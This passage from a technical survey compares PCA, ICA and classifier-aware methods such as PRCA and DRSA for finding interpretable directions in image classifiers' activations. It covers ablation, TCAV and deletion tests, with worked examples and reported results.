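Recent studies of vision models tend to use one of the two methods or neither. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) compares sparse dictionary learning, a form of k-means, and sparse autoencoders at successive layers, with eight times as many concepts as channels, which is more directions than PCA or ICA can return. K-means gave the lowest reconstruction error in most layers, although it had the highest in Fel and colleagues' comparison with PCA and NMF. The results probably differ because the newer study uses k-means only to find the directions, then combines several of them to reconstruct each activation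 vector.

*Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) applies ICA to models that process images and text together. It fits ICA separately at each layer of the language model, using the activations at positions that represent parts of an image. To interpret a component, it maps the highest-scoring positions at each end of the component back to regions of the image and looks at the objects, colours and locations there.

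Liu and Han cite *Discovering universal geometry in embeddings with ICA*, by Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), among the earlier studies in which ICA found interpretable components. That paper deals with embeddings, which represent a whole word or image as one vector, and a direction in an embedding may not correspond to one in a classifier's hidden layers.

### From language models to image classifiers

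No large study has compared PCA and ICA in deep vision layers, so ICA Lens is the best evidence that ICA's axes are more useful in a modern network. Its lessons about fitting should carry over to image classifiers, because FastICA is the same algorithm whatever the data represent. An analyst who uses it there should report how many components converged and check for unusually long activation vectors.

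Normalising the rows is harder to justify for an image classifier. In the two-channel example, a patch with stripes has the uncentred activation (1, 0), one with lettering has (0.6, 0.8), and one with both has their sum, (1.6, 0.8). Dividing by length leaves the first two unchanged but turns the third into (0.89, 0.45), as if each concept were present at only 56% strength. The activations are then no longer a linear mixture of independent strengths, as ICA assumes. A patch with neither concept has length zero, so it has no direction. If a real patch is nearly blank, normalising amplifies any noise in it.

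ICA's advantage over PCA may also be smaller for images than for language. Many of the language-model components respond to a single word. One in the first layer of GPT-2 Small responds to "after" and has an excess kurtosis of 298, the same as an on–off concept present in about 0.33% of positions. Words suit ICA well because they are either present or absent, and most are rare. Visual concepts such as fur are more graded, often cover many neighbouring positions, and tend to occur with other concepts.

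Liu and Han found that components with higher kurtosis generally became active with less of the preceding text, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. If something similar holds for images, a classifier's most non-Gaussian components will tend to represent local textures and edges, and components for whole objects will rank lower by kurtosis.

Liu and Han compared ICA with PCA, sparse autoencoders and another dictionary method, but not with a model's individual coordinates. Bau and colleagues found that single channels in image classifiers detect many more concepts than random axes do, so the channels are already a reasonable choice of axes. Outperforming PCA therefore doesn't show that ICA improves on reading the channels directly.

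## Testing whether the classifier uses a direction

A component can have a large variance, or scores that are far from Gaussian, without affecting the classifier's output. A classifier uses a component if changing the component's score, while keeping the activation plausible, changes the output. Let a be an activation vector, d the component's writing direction and g the function that the remaining layers compute, for example the class score for "zebra". Raising the component's score by t and leaving all other scores alone turns a into a + td, so the question is whether

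g(a + td) ≠ g(a)

for changes t that keep the activation similar to those of real images. A component may affect the score for "zebra" but not the one for "police van", so a claim about use has to specify the output and the images.

### Variance does not imply use

In the two-channel example of stripes and lettering, the principal components were (2, 1)/√5, with 80% of the variance, and (1, −2)/√5, with 20%. Now add an output that weights the two channels by (1, −2):

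g = x₁ − 2x₂

These weights are perpendicular to the first component, so the output depends only on the second. The output is 3.33 for patches with only stripes, −3.33 for patches with only lettering, and zero for patches with both or neither. Removing the first component discards 80% of the variance but leaves these outputs unchanged.

In terms of the concepts' strengths, the same output is s₁ − s₂. Stripes raise it and lettering lowers it by the same amount, so the classifier uses both of ICA's components but only one of PCA's. Both descriptions are correct, although people would recognise stripes and lettering more easily than the contrast between them. If the weights were (1, −0.75), the output would be s₁, and the classifier would use one of ICA's components and both of PCA's. Showing that the classifier uses a component therefore doesn't establish whether that component represents a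 single concept.

### Removing a component

Mean ablation replaces a component's score with its average. If r is the reading direction, scaled so that r·d = 1, and ā is the average activation, the edited activation is

a′ = a − (r·(a − ā)) d

The analyst then compares g(a′) with g(a), or measures how much accuracy falls. For a principal component, r and d are the same vector. For components that aren't orthogonal, the reading direction determines how much of the writing direction to remove.

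For stripes, the reading direction is (1, −0.75) and the writing direction is (1, 0). Removing stripes with both directions changes the output from s₁ − s₂ to −s₂, which is correct. Using only (1, 0) sets channel 1 to its average. This also removes the part of lettering in that channel, so the output becomes −1.6s₂, which exaggerates the effect of lettering. Projecting out only the reading direction is worse. It brings the score for stripes to zero but leaves 0.6s₁ along the writing direction for lettering. This replaces stripes with weaker lettering, and the output becomes −0.6s₁ − s₂.

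The average change in the output can also mislead. Centred scores average zero, so if the output is linear, the changes cancel over the whole dataset even when the component matters a lot. It is better to report the average size of the change, the results for each class, or the loss of accuracy.

Mean ablation can miss a component that the classifier uses if another component can take its place. Suppose a network recognises a car from either its wheels or its headlights. Removing the component for wheels has little effect while the one for headlights remains. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that this often happens in language models, where several components of a sparse autoencoder may represent one concept. It recommends steering instead, which means adding a multiple of the component's writing direction to the activation. Steering avoids the redundancy problem, but a large addition may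 produce an activation that no real input would.

CRAFT handles redundancy differently, by multiplying all the scores by random numbers between zero and one. It then estimates how much of the resulting variance in the output involves each component, alone or in combination with others. The wheels now affect the output whenever the random numbers make the headlights weak.

Mean ablation also misses a concept that is equally strong in every picture, such as the head in a set of dog pictures, because replacing a constant score with its average changes nothing. Using the average over all classes avoids this, provided the analyst has a writing direction for the head.

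### Directional derivatives

A derivative measures the effect of a very small change instead of a complete removal. Kim and colleagues use it in testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). For an activation a, the sensitivity to a direction d is

S = ∇g(a)·d

where ∇g(a), the gradient, lists how quickly the output changes with each channel. The TCAV score for a class is the fraction of its images for which S is positive. Kim and colleagues use a t-test to check whether the scores from repeated runs differ from 0.5 on average.

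The TCAV score depends on the sign of the derivative, not its size. In the two-channel example, S is 1 for stripes and −1 for lettering in every patch, so stripes score 1 and lettering scores 0. Stripes would still score 1 if they raised the output by only 0.001 per unit. *α-TCAV* (2026) notes that the score measures how common positive derivatives are, and interprets values near 0.5 as neutral. But a concept that strongly raises the output for half the images and strongly lowers it for the other half also scores 0.5, even though the classifier clearly uses it.

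The test has to use the writing direction. If another output depends only on channel 2, which stripes don't affect, its derivative is zero along the writing direction for stripes but −0.75 along the reading direction, (1, −0.75). Someone who used the reading direction would wrongly conclude that stripes count against the class in every image.

Pahde and colleagues demonstrated this error with trained classifiers. They generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as the beak or the wings, and chose the other parts at random. A classifier that does well on these pictures has to use the defining part, so its TCAV score should be far from 0.5. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, directions based on average activations gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the weights of linear classifiers understated the dependence on the defining part. In ResNet18 all the methods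 got perfect scores, although none located the parts well in the images.

A derivative measures only the effect of very small changes to an activation. If the output has levelled off, the derivative may be zero even though removing the component would change the prediction. Doumanoglou and colleagues use a related test, RCAV, which moves the activation a finite distance along the writing direction, measures the change in the class probability, and compares it with the effect of random directions. This comparison is useful for PCA and ICA too, because almost any direction has some effect on some output.

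Each of these results applies to a single layer. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that concept vectors from different layers can have inconsistent effects, so a direction that matters in one layer may have no equivalent in the next.

### Contributions to one prediction

TCAV measures how the output would respond to more of a concept, even in an image that contains none of it. Gradient times input also takes into account how much is there. If uᵢ is the score of component i and dᵢ its writing direction, the component's contribution is

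φᵢ = uᵢ (∇g(a)·dᵢ)

For a patch with only stripes, the centred scores are 3 for stripes and −0.33 for lettering. Their contributions are 3 × 1 = 3 and −0.33 × (−1) = 0.33, which add up to the output of 3.33. With uncentred scores, stripes contribute 3.33 and lettering contributes nothing. Both answers are correct, but they use different baselines. Centred scores compare the patch with an average patch, which contains a little lettering, while uncentred scores compare it with a patch that contains neither concept.

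Contributions can also cancel. In a patch with both concepts, stripes contribute 3 and lettering contributes −3. Both PCA components contribute 0, so the explanation doesn't show that the two concepts have opposite effects.

Gradient times input fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose the output equals the component's score up to one and stays at one for higher scores. At a score of three, the gradient is zero, so the estimated contribution is also zero, although removing the component would lower the output from one to zero. Integrated gradients average the gradient along the path from the baseline, here zero, to the actual score. The average is 1/3, and multiplying it by three gives the correct contribution of one.

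### Deletion and insertion curves

To check a ranking of components, an analyst can remove them one at a time, starting with the most important, and plot the output after each step. A good ranking makes this deletion curve fall quickly. For an insertion curve, the analyst starts with none of the components and adds them back in the same order, so a good ranking makes the curve rise quickly. The area under each curve summarises the result in one number.

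Fel and colleagues prove that gradient times input and integrated gradients rank components optimally in the last hidden layer. The class score there is a constant plus one term for each component, so the best ranking runs from the largest term to the smallest. A plain derivative may not produce this ranking, because it ignores how strongly each component is present. For earlier layers, Fel and colleagues compared eight ways of estimating importance on four blocks of a ResNet50 and found that the estimates generally became more faithful towards the end of the network.

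The theorem applies only to rankings of the same components, so deletion curves can be misleading when used to choose between PCA and ICA. For a patch with only stripes, removing PCA's second component reduces the output from 3.33 to zero. Removing ICA's stripes component leaves 0.33, and the output reaches zero only when the lettering component is removed too. PCA has the steeper curve, even though its component mixes two concepts, because one of its axes happens to line up with the output weights.

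When PCA and ICA span the same subspace, their curves can differ only between the two endpoints. A faster drop shows that fewer components account for the effect, but it doesn't show whether people would recognise those components.

### Activations outside the normal range

Each of these tests except the plain derivative may give the later layers an activation unlike any they receive from real images. In the two-channel example, a patch with only stripes has the activation (3.33, 0) before centring. Ablating the first principal component changes this to (1.2, −1.07), but no channel can be negative after a ReLU. Ablating the independent component for stripes gives (0.33, 0), the activation of a patch with faint stripes.

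The negative value doesn't affect the output here, because the edit doesn't change x₁ − 2x₂. But suppose the next layer also has a unit that adds 5 × ReLU(−x₂) to the output. Real activations never make channel 2 negative, so this unit always outputs zero on them. Ablating the first component activates the unit and raises the output from 3.33 to 8.67. An analyst would conclude that the classifier uses the first component, although its score makes no difference to the output for any real patch.

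In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish harmless edits from "pernicious" ones. An edit is harmless to a claim about the output if it lies in the behavioural null space, the set of changes that don't affect the later layers' output. It is pernicious if it activates hidden pathways, which may produce the effect the analyst expected for the wrong reason. An edit may also cause changes that appear only in other contexts, so the test misses them.

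Grant and colleagues show that unrealistic activations are hard to avoid. Suppose the activations for a class fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives the point (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. They prove that exchanging coordinates eventually produces points outside almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common kinds of intervention on language models, and all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution, even where the model behaved as researchers had predicted. A successful intervention therefore isn't enough to establish how the model normally works, although this doesn't invalidate the original findings.

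Reconstructing activations from components raises the same problem. Fel and colleagues measured the distance from reconstructed activations to the nearest real ones in three image classifiers. PCA's reconstructions were the furthest away in all three. In EfficientNetV2, the distance was 2.44 for PCA, 1.98 for NMF and 1.76 for k-means. However, in MobileNetV2 the distances were nearly equal, at 0.16, 0.15 and 0.15.

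Several precautions keep edits closer to real activations:

- **Use observed scores.** Doumanoglou and colleagues choose the new score from images with or without the concept, for example their average or a high or low quantile.
- **Preserve the concept's strength.** *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes replacing one concept with another in proportion to how strongly the original is present, instead of adding a fixed amount everywhere.
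- **Follow the shape of the data.** *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight-line edits with edits along the curved surface that real activations form. On the circle of edge orientations, a straight line from 0° to 180° passes through the centre, where there is no edge at all, but a path around the circle passes through real orientations.

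An analyst should also measure how unusual the edited activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares each edited activation with the original by angle and length, and checks whether the differences are within the normal variation between inputs. Angles between uncentred activations can be a weak check, because a large shared average makes all activations point in similar directions. Neither measure would necessarily reveal a channel with an impossible negative value.

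### Principal components and neurons in AlexNet

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) most directly tests whether high-variance directions matter to an image classifier. It compares principal components with neurons (channels, in convolutional layers) in every layer of the 2012 classifier AlexNet. The paper measures the share of variance each set of axes explains, how ablation affects accuracy, and how well people can interpret the axes.

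In fc1, the first fully connected layer, the top 42 principal components explain 80% of the variance. Explaining the same share with individual neurons takes the 2,782 highest-variance neurons out of 4,096. PCA never needs more axes than any other orthogonal set, but a gap this large shows that the neurons' activations are strongly correlated. Studying neurons one at a time therefore means studying much of the same variation repeatedly.

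The number of components needed depends heavily on the cut-off and the layer. *NISP* (2017) reports that AlexNet's last hidden layer needs 2,234 of 4,096 principal components to reach 95% of the variance, so the 42 components in fc1 are not evidence that the whole network works in a few dozen dimensions.

In the ablation test, Dey and colleagues removed axes cumulatively, in order of variance, and measured accuracy on ImageNet after each step. In most layers, removing the highest-variance principal components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of highest-variance neurons. Variance is therefore a useful guide to importance in AlexNet, though the two-channel example shows that it isn't always one.

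However, removing 42 components from fc1 takes away 80% of the variance, while removing 42 neurons takes away far less. Part of the difference in accuracy may come from the larger change to the activations, which could also push them further from their normal range. Comparing edits that remove the same amount of variance would test how much of the difference this explains.

In the interpretability test, 22 participants saw two rows of images for each component or neuron. One row showed images in order from one end of the axis to the other, and the second showed the same images in random order. Participants had to pick the row with a coherent progression. In every layer, they were more accurate on average for principal components than for neurons, with the largest differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. This is evidence that people can see a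 gradual change along the components, but weaker evidence that each one represents a single concept, because a row that changes smoothly from stripes to lettering would also pass the test.

These results are compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that rotating AlexNet's channels at random removes most of its concept detectors. High-variance principal components are very different from random directions, and showing a smooth progression is a different standard from detecting a labelled concept.

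Dey and colleagues didn't test ICA in this work, so their results can't show whether PCA's axes are better or worse than ICA's.

### Features of the activations or of the model

Some interpretability researchers make a more general objection to PCA, ICA and sparse autoencoders. They argue that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations, which describe their statistical structure, instead of features of the model, which are the units that its later computations work with. The argument has four premises:

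1. Activations contain structure from the data that the network doesn't use. If two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, the activations will reflect that curve even if the network treats the inputs as unrelated.
2. Several dictionaries can describe the same activations well, and the best one by a statistical criterion may not match the later layers. For red and blue squares and circles, a sparse method may prefer four entries, such as "red square", because only one is active at a time. The network may instead read colour and shape separately.
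3. Computing a useful quantity creates by-products. A layer may need ten neurons to approximate x², although later layers use only one direction in that ten-dimensional space.
4. The activations alone don't reveal which structure the later layers use. That information is in the rest of the network.

So a method that uses only the activations can't reliably find the model's own features. A simple example lets us check a smaller version of the third premise. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and later layers use only their sum, |x|. PCA's first component is the difference between the two neurons, which is x itself. It has 80% of the variance, but the output depends only on the second component. Kurtosis doesn't distinguish the two components, since the scores on both have an excess kurtosis of −1.2. PCA and a kurtosis-based ICA both find the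 direction the output depends on, but their results don't show which direction that is.

An analyst can decompose the activations first and test the components afterwards. Ablation would quickly show that the output ignores x in this example. This is a good answer to the first and third premises, because it filters out directions with no effect. It is less effective against the second, because an effect on the output doesn't show that the classifier treats a direction as a unit. Editing either "red square" or "red" may change the output, and in the two-channel example, so does editing the stripes, the lettering or the contrast between them.

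Another reply is that people don't always need the model's own units to understand a prediction. If "red square" and "red circle" cover all the red objects, adding their effects gives the effect of "red", and both descriptions can help. Defenders of the argument object that this reply would justify almost any set of axes, since the individual channels also contain all the information. Their objection goes too far, because people find some axes much easier to understand than others, but it does mean that we need separate evidence for whether axes are easy to understand and whether they match the model's computation.

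The examples show that the problem can occur, but not how often. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured a closely related gap between how well a component's activity correlates with a behaviour and how much editing the component changes that behaviour. They studied four pairs of language models and sparse autoencoders. Researchers often use such correlations to choose which components to edit. In one example, a model was asked which language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the component that ranked first on a standard importance score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

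Guo and colleagues then tried to predict whether each ablation would raise or lower the output. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient gave the right sign for 91–97%, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe, a model that predicts the output from a component's score. The probe's results look worse than guessing partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The probe used only the last position in the text, so it predicted zero for components that were active only at earlier positions.

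The gradient usually predicted the sign of the effect correctly when Guo and colleagues steered by as much as a component's highest observed activation. At five times that amount, its estimate of the effect's size was off by more than half for most components. The gradient is therefore a good way to choose which components to test, but checking a claim about a large edit requires making the edit.

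Guo and colleagues also prove that scores based on observed activations and outputs can't determine the effect of an edit in a direction along which the observed activations never vary. This matters less for PCA and ICA, because the data used to find their writing directions always varies along those directions. The experiments in the same paper are more relevant. The scores tested there took the output into account, whereas variance and kurtosis are calculated without it, so there is little reason to expect either to predict the effects of edits better than those scores did. But the experiments covered only language models, and the size of the gap may be different in image classifiers.

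Gradients can also help to find directions. When the later layers use a single weighted sum, as with |x|, the gradient is always parallel to that sum's weights, so PCA on the gradients finds the direction. In the two-channel example, this gives (1, −2), the contrast that the output depends on. But that direction alone can't separate stripes from lettering, which also requires information from the activations or from other outputs that respond to the two concepts differently.

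## Choosing directions by their effect on the output

PCA on the gradients doesn't use the activations, and ordinary PCA doesn't use their effect on the classifier's output. Several methods use both to choose directions, instead of testing the directions afterwards.

### Re-ranking the singular directions

The simplest approach keeps the directions that PCA would find and changes their order. Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, average each image's activations over positions and compute the singular directions of the resulting table. For each direction u and each image, they multiply the activation's score, u·a, by the slope of the output in that direction, u·∇g:

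(u·a)(u·∇g)

This is gradient times input again. For each direction, the method averages the product over the images of a class, subtracts the average for all other classes, and divides by the standard deviation for those other classes. The directions with the highest results become the candidate concepts for that class.

Averaging signed effects across images can hide a direction that matters. Suppose a direction adds 3 to the class score in half of the images and subtracts 3 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, the same as that of a direction the classifier ignores, so a direction that adds 0.1 in every image would rank above it. Averaging the absolute values would fix this, but the ranking would no longer separate evidence for the class from evidence against it.

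The formula that Graziani and colleagues give for convolutional networks multiplies activations and gradients channel by channel before taking the dot product with u, so reversing u, whose sign is arbitrary, reverses the sign of the result. A direction that has no effect on the output can also get a large value. In the two-channel example with the output x₁ − 2x₂, moving along the first principal component, (2, 1)/√5, doesn't change the output. For a patch with the activation (3.33, 0), the product of score and slope is correctly zero, but the channel-by-channel formula gives 2.98.

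Graziani and colleagues applied the method to a late layer of Inception-V3. The top direction for "zebra" responded to the animal's coat, and the one for "bubble" to glossy reflections. The top direction for "police van" responded to the van's graphics and tyres, but also to dogs' chests. To separate such mixtures, they clustered the images that scored highest on a direction and used each cluster's average activation as a new vector. This split the police-van direction into one vector for the van's markings and one for dog fur. Unlike the original directions, the new vectors are not perpendicular. In a test, 30 people picked the odd one out of five image regions 88% of the time.

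To check that the classifier uses the directions, they took the top five for each class and zeroed the layer's weights corresponding to each direction's largest entries. Accuracy on 1,000 validation images fell from 76.2% to 67.6%, compared with 73.4% when they zeroed random weights. So the directions identify important weights. But zeroing these weights doesn't remove the directions themselves, and the comparison is with random weights rather than the directions with the largest singular values, so we can't tell how much the gradients contributed.

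### Principal relevant component analysis

Changing the order of the singular directions doesn't help if none of them lines up with what the classifier uses. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, put the classifier's response into the search itself. They pair every activation vector a with a context vector c, which records how the class score responds to each channel. The simplest context vector is the gradient. The relevance of a direction u is then

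R = (u·a)(u·c)

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the unit vector with the largest average relevance, which is uᵀE[acᵀ]u. The matrix E[acᵀ] usually isn't symmetric, but uᵀMu equals uᵀMᵀu for any square matrix M, so we can average the matrix with its transpose:

E[R] = ½ uᵀΣu, where Σ = E[acᵀ + caᵀ]

As in PCA, maximising the average relevance over unit vectors u gives Σu = λu. The average relevance of the solution is λ/2, and later components are the remaining eigenvectors in order of eigenvalue. If c = a, then Σ is 2E[aaᵀ] and PRCA becomes PCA without centring. Otherwise an eigenvalue, unlike a variance, can be negative, in which case the component counts against the class on average.

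PRCA solves two problems that PCA and ICA could not. It doesn't centre the activations, so a dog's head that appears equally strongly in every picture still has relevance if the class score depends on it. PRCA also finds the right direction in the example where a layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) and the output is their sum, |x|. The average activation is (0.25, 0.25) and the gradient is always (1, 1), so the top eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2, the only direction that affects the output.

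A constant gradient can also be a weakness. In the last hidden layer of many classifiers, the class score is a fixed weighted sum of the averaged activations, so c is the same for every image. Then

Σ = ācᵀ + cāᵀ

where ā is the average activation. The variation between images has dropped out completely. This matrix has only one positive eigenvalue at most, and its eigenvector lies halfway between the directions of ā and c. However many concepts support the class, PRCA returns one direction for all of them.

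That direction need not match a concept, even when the patches contain only one. Suppose every patch contains only stripes, with the activation (1, 0), and the output is again x₁ − 2x₂. PRCA returns (0.85, −0.53), which is 32° from the writing direction for stripes. Its relevance is 1.62, although the output is only 1, and the second component has a relevance of −0.62. This negative relevance comes from the choice of axes, but an analyst might mistake the second component for a concept that counts against the class.

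### How PRCA compares with PCA

Chormai and colleagues compute their context vectors with more elaborate attribution methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Shapley values. LRP passes the class score back through the network, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs according to how much they contributed. The Shapley value of an input is the average effect of adding it to different subsets of the other inputs. With either method, each entry of the context vector is roughly a channel's share of the score divided by that channel's activation.

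The experiments cover 50 ImageNet classes in three classifiers (two versions of VGG16 and the newer NFNet-F0) and seven scene classes in a ResNet18. For each class, the researchers sampled 20 random positions from each of 500 training images.

On the TorchVision version of VGG16, with relevance computed by LRP, the first PRCA component had an average relevance of 13.63, compared with 1.81 for the first component of uncentred PCA and 11.47 for the whole layer. PRCA was certain to score higher than PCA because it maximises relevance. Chormai and colleagues attribute its excess over the whole layer to negative contributions that PRCA leaves out. Some of these may be real evidence against the class, but the stripes example shows that the choice of axes can also create them.

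Their other test is more independent. They made a heatmap of the pixels that contribute through a single component, then erased 16 by 16 pixel patches of the image, starting with the most relevant, and filled the gaps from the surroundings. The table gives the area under the curve of the class score, so lower numbers are better:

| Network and attribution method | Whole layer | Random direction | Most relevant channel | PCA | PRCA |
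|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (TorchVision), LRP | 5.97 | 9.28 | 7.67 | 7.92 | 5.36 |
| VGG16 (Network Dissection), LRP | 4.98 | 8.22 | 6.81 | 6.45 | 4.91 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 3.75 | 5.46 | 4.55 | 6.64 | 3.84 |
| VGG16 (TorchVision), Shapley | 5.30 | 8.82 | 7.30 | 6.07 | 5.75 |
| VGG16 (Network Dissection), Shapley | 4.98 | 8.06 | 6.93 | 5.85 | 5.56 |
| ResNet18, LRP | 3.60 | 4.81 | 3.98 | 3.89 | 3.80 |

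PRCA beats PCA in every row, and a single PRCA component locates the important pixels about as well as the whole layer does. On NFNet-F0, the principal component does worse than a random direction. But PRCA's advantage varies a lot. It is 2.56 on the TorchVision VGG16 with LRP, only 0.32 on the same network with Shapley values, and 0.09 on ResNet18, which is well within the error bars. The researchers used ResNet18's last convolutional layer, which is followed only by averaging and a weighted sum, so the context vectors may have varied little.

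### Disentangled relevant subspace analysis

PRCA concentrates relevance in as few directions as possible, which is the wrong aim for someone who wants to tell a basketball from a jersey. For that purpose, Chormai and colleagues propose disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA). It divides the whole activation space into K perpendicular subspaces. If the columns of Uₖ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning subspace k, the relevance of that subspace for one activation is

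Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa)·(Uₖᵀc)

DRSA replaces negative values of Rₖ with zero and computes the root mean square over all activations, rₖ. It then looks for the subspaces that maximise

((√r₁ + √r₂ + … + √r_K) / K)²

The root mean square favours subspaces that are highly relevant to a few activations. A relevance of 1 in each of ten patches gives rₖ = 1, but a relevance of 10 in one patch and zero in the other nine gives rₖ = 3.16. The square roots favour an even division of relevance between subspaces. With K = 2, the objective is 4 when r₁ and r₂ are both 4, but 2 when r₁ is 8 and r₂ is 0.

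The algorithm searches for the best subspaces by gradient ascent because no formula gives them directly. It starts from random perpendicular axes and makes them perpendicular again after each step. Chormai and colleagues run it three times and keep the result with the highest objective value.

DRSA has the same nested form as independent subspace analysis, and ICA is a special case of DRSA if the objective sums the squares of rₖ instead of their square roots. In this special case, c = a, the activations are whitened, and every subspace has one dimension. The relevance of a direction u is then (u·a)², so the objective is the sum of the average fourth powers of the scores u·a. For whitened data, maximising that sum is the same as maximising total kurtosis.

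DRSA doesn't whiten the activations, so its subspaces are perpendicular in the layer's own space. Unlike ICA, it therefore can't return two writing directions that are 53° apart, like those for stripes and lettering in the worked example.

The perpendicular subspaces do guarantee conservation. Together they fill the whole space, so U₁U₁ᵀ + … + U_KU_Kᵀ is the identity matrix and

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K = a·c

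The right-hand side is the total relevance of all the channels, which for suitable attribution methods at least approximately equals the class score. DRSA thus divides the score into parts that sum to this total. Random perpendicular subspaces have the same property, so conservation is not evidence that the parts are meaningful.

A second attribution step traces each subspace's relevance back to the pixels and gives one heatmap per subspace. For "basketball" in VGG16, the four heatmaps highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

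To test the separation, Chormai and colleagues erased the most relevant patches from all four heatmaps in parallel. On the TorchVision VGG16 with LRP, the area under the curve (lower is better) was 2.81 for DRSA, 3.20 for the same method with c replaced by a, 3.36 for groups of channels that detect the same labelled concept, and 4.07 for random subspaces. A single heatmap scored 5.97, so much of the improvement came from using four heatmaps instead of one. Including the classifier's response helped in five of the six settings, but on NFNet-F0 both versions scored 1.96.

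The version with c = a resembles ICA, but it doesn't whiten and its subspaces have many dimensions. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether DRSA is better than ICA. It also gives higher scores to heatmaps that cover different parts of a picture, so it is a poor test for concepts that occupy the same place, such as an object's colour and texture.

### A classifier that relied on watermarks

Many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, and earlier researchers found that the TorchVision VGG16 uses it to recognise the class. Chormai and colleagues ran DRSA on this class with four subspaces, and the heatmap for one of them clearly marked the watermark. The relevance of that subspace separated watermarked images from the rest with a score of 0.909, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An older method, which clusters whole heatmaps, scored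 0.842.

They then tried to remove the watermark's effect. They took validation images of cartons and of four classes that the network tends to confuse with them, such as crates and envelopes, and added watermarks to a quarter of the non-carton images. Accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. When the watermark subspace's relevance exceeded its average, they subtracted it from the "carton" score, which raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images raised accuracy slightly more, by 4.8 points, but requires creating those images first.

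Correcting for the subspace changed the predictions in the expected way, which is good evidence that it captures something the classifier relies on. The subspace also held contributions besides the watermark's, especially negative ones, so Chormai and colleagues subtracted only the excess. DRSA doesn't label its subspaces, so a person still had to look at the heatmaps and recognise that one of them showed a flaw.

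### Learning reading and writing directions in pairs

PRCA and DRSA use the same vectors for reading and writing. In their 2025 work on encoding–decoding direction pairs, Doumanoglou and colleagues learn separate vectors for the two. The decoding, or reading, directions belong to concept detectors trained for sparse scores, as in their earlier rotation method. Unlike in that method, the directions don't have to be perpendicular, and a new penalty stops any one detector from responding to too many patches.

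For the encoding, or writing, direction of a concept, they use the covariance of the activations with the concept's score, divided by the variance of the score. However, they compute it only over patches in which the detector finds the concept. Otherwise, concepts that exclude each other would distort the result. Their artificial test data have three concepts, exactly one of which is present in each patch. Absent concepts have strengths between 0 and 2.25, and present ones between 2.75 and 5. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the writing directions, the covariance over all patches gives

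w₁ − 0.40w₂ − 0.40w₃

for the first concept, because the other two are weak whenever it is strong. Among patches that contain the first concept, all three strengths vary independently and the formula gives w₁. The researchers confirmed that the restricted version recovers the true directions. A further penalty keeps each reading direction perpendicular to the other concepts' writing directions. Without it, the typical error in the recovered strengths rose from 0.06 to 0.31.

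In a step called uncertainty region alignment, the algorithm moves an image's activations to a point where every detector is undecided, and adjusts the directions so that the classifier's predictions there are as uncertain as possible. One version moves the activations to the nearest such point, and the other moves them only along the writing directions. Both assume that a classifier with ambiguous evidence about every concept should be unable to choose a class. This avoids having to know in advance which concepts support which classes, but the assumption is strong. A real patch is rarely ambiguous about every concept at once, so the classifier's behaviour at that point may be a poor guide to how it treats real images.

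Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the pairs on the last convolutional layers of five networks. They measured precision, the share of a detector's positive patches that really contain its labelled concept, and influence, which they measure with the RCAV test. For each class, the influence score records how consistently a step along the writing direction raises or lowers the class's probability, and they average its absolute value over all directions and classes. The table shows the results with seven directions for every eight channels, using the version that moves only along writing directions:

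| Network | Precision: PCA | Precision: NMF | Precision: pairs | Influence: PCA | Influence: NMF | Influence: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet | 0.28 | – | 0.74 | 0.95 | – | 0.94 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

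The pairs match labelled concepts far better than principal components do, and better than NMF except on VGG16. Surprisingly, PCA had the highest or joint highest influence score in four of the five networks, even though it ignores the classifier's response. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a less interpretable direction mixes several concepts and so affects more classes. This raises its score because the measure averages over every class, so a direction that matters only for "zebra" scores low. A high score is therefore not a good reason to prefer PCA, especially as the measure also ignores how large each change in probability is.

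With alignment, many more directions significantly affected at least one class in ResNet50 and EfficientNet. The count rose from 370 to 1,353 of 1,792 directions in ResNet50 and from 93 to 673 of 1,120 in EfficientNet, but it barely changed in ResNet18, from 291 to 304 of 448. The version with alignment also included the penalty that ties reading and writing directions together, so alignment may not account for the whole increase.

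Edits along the writing directions can change predictions in ways that make sense. ResNet18 classified one picture as a driveway with 69% confidence. When the researchers replaced the encoding of the building in its activations with that of an aeroplane, it predicted "runway" with 57% confidence. This is one chosen example, but a principal component that mixed aeroplanes with several other things would not allow such a specific edit.

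### Dependence on the attribution method, the class and the data

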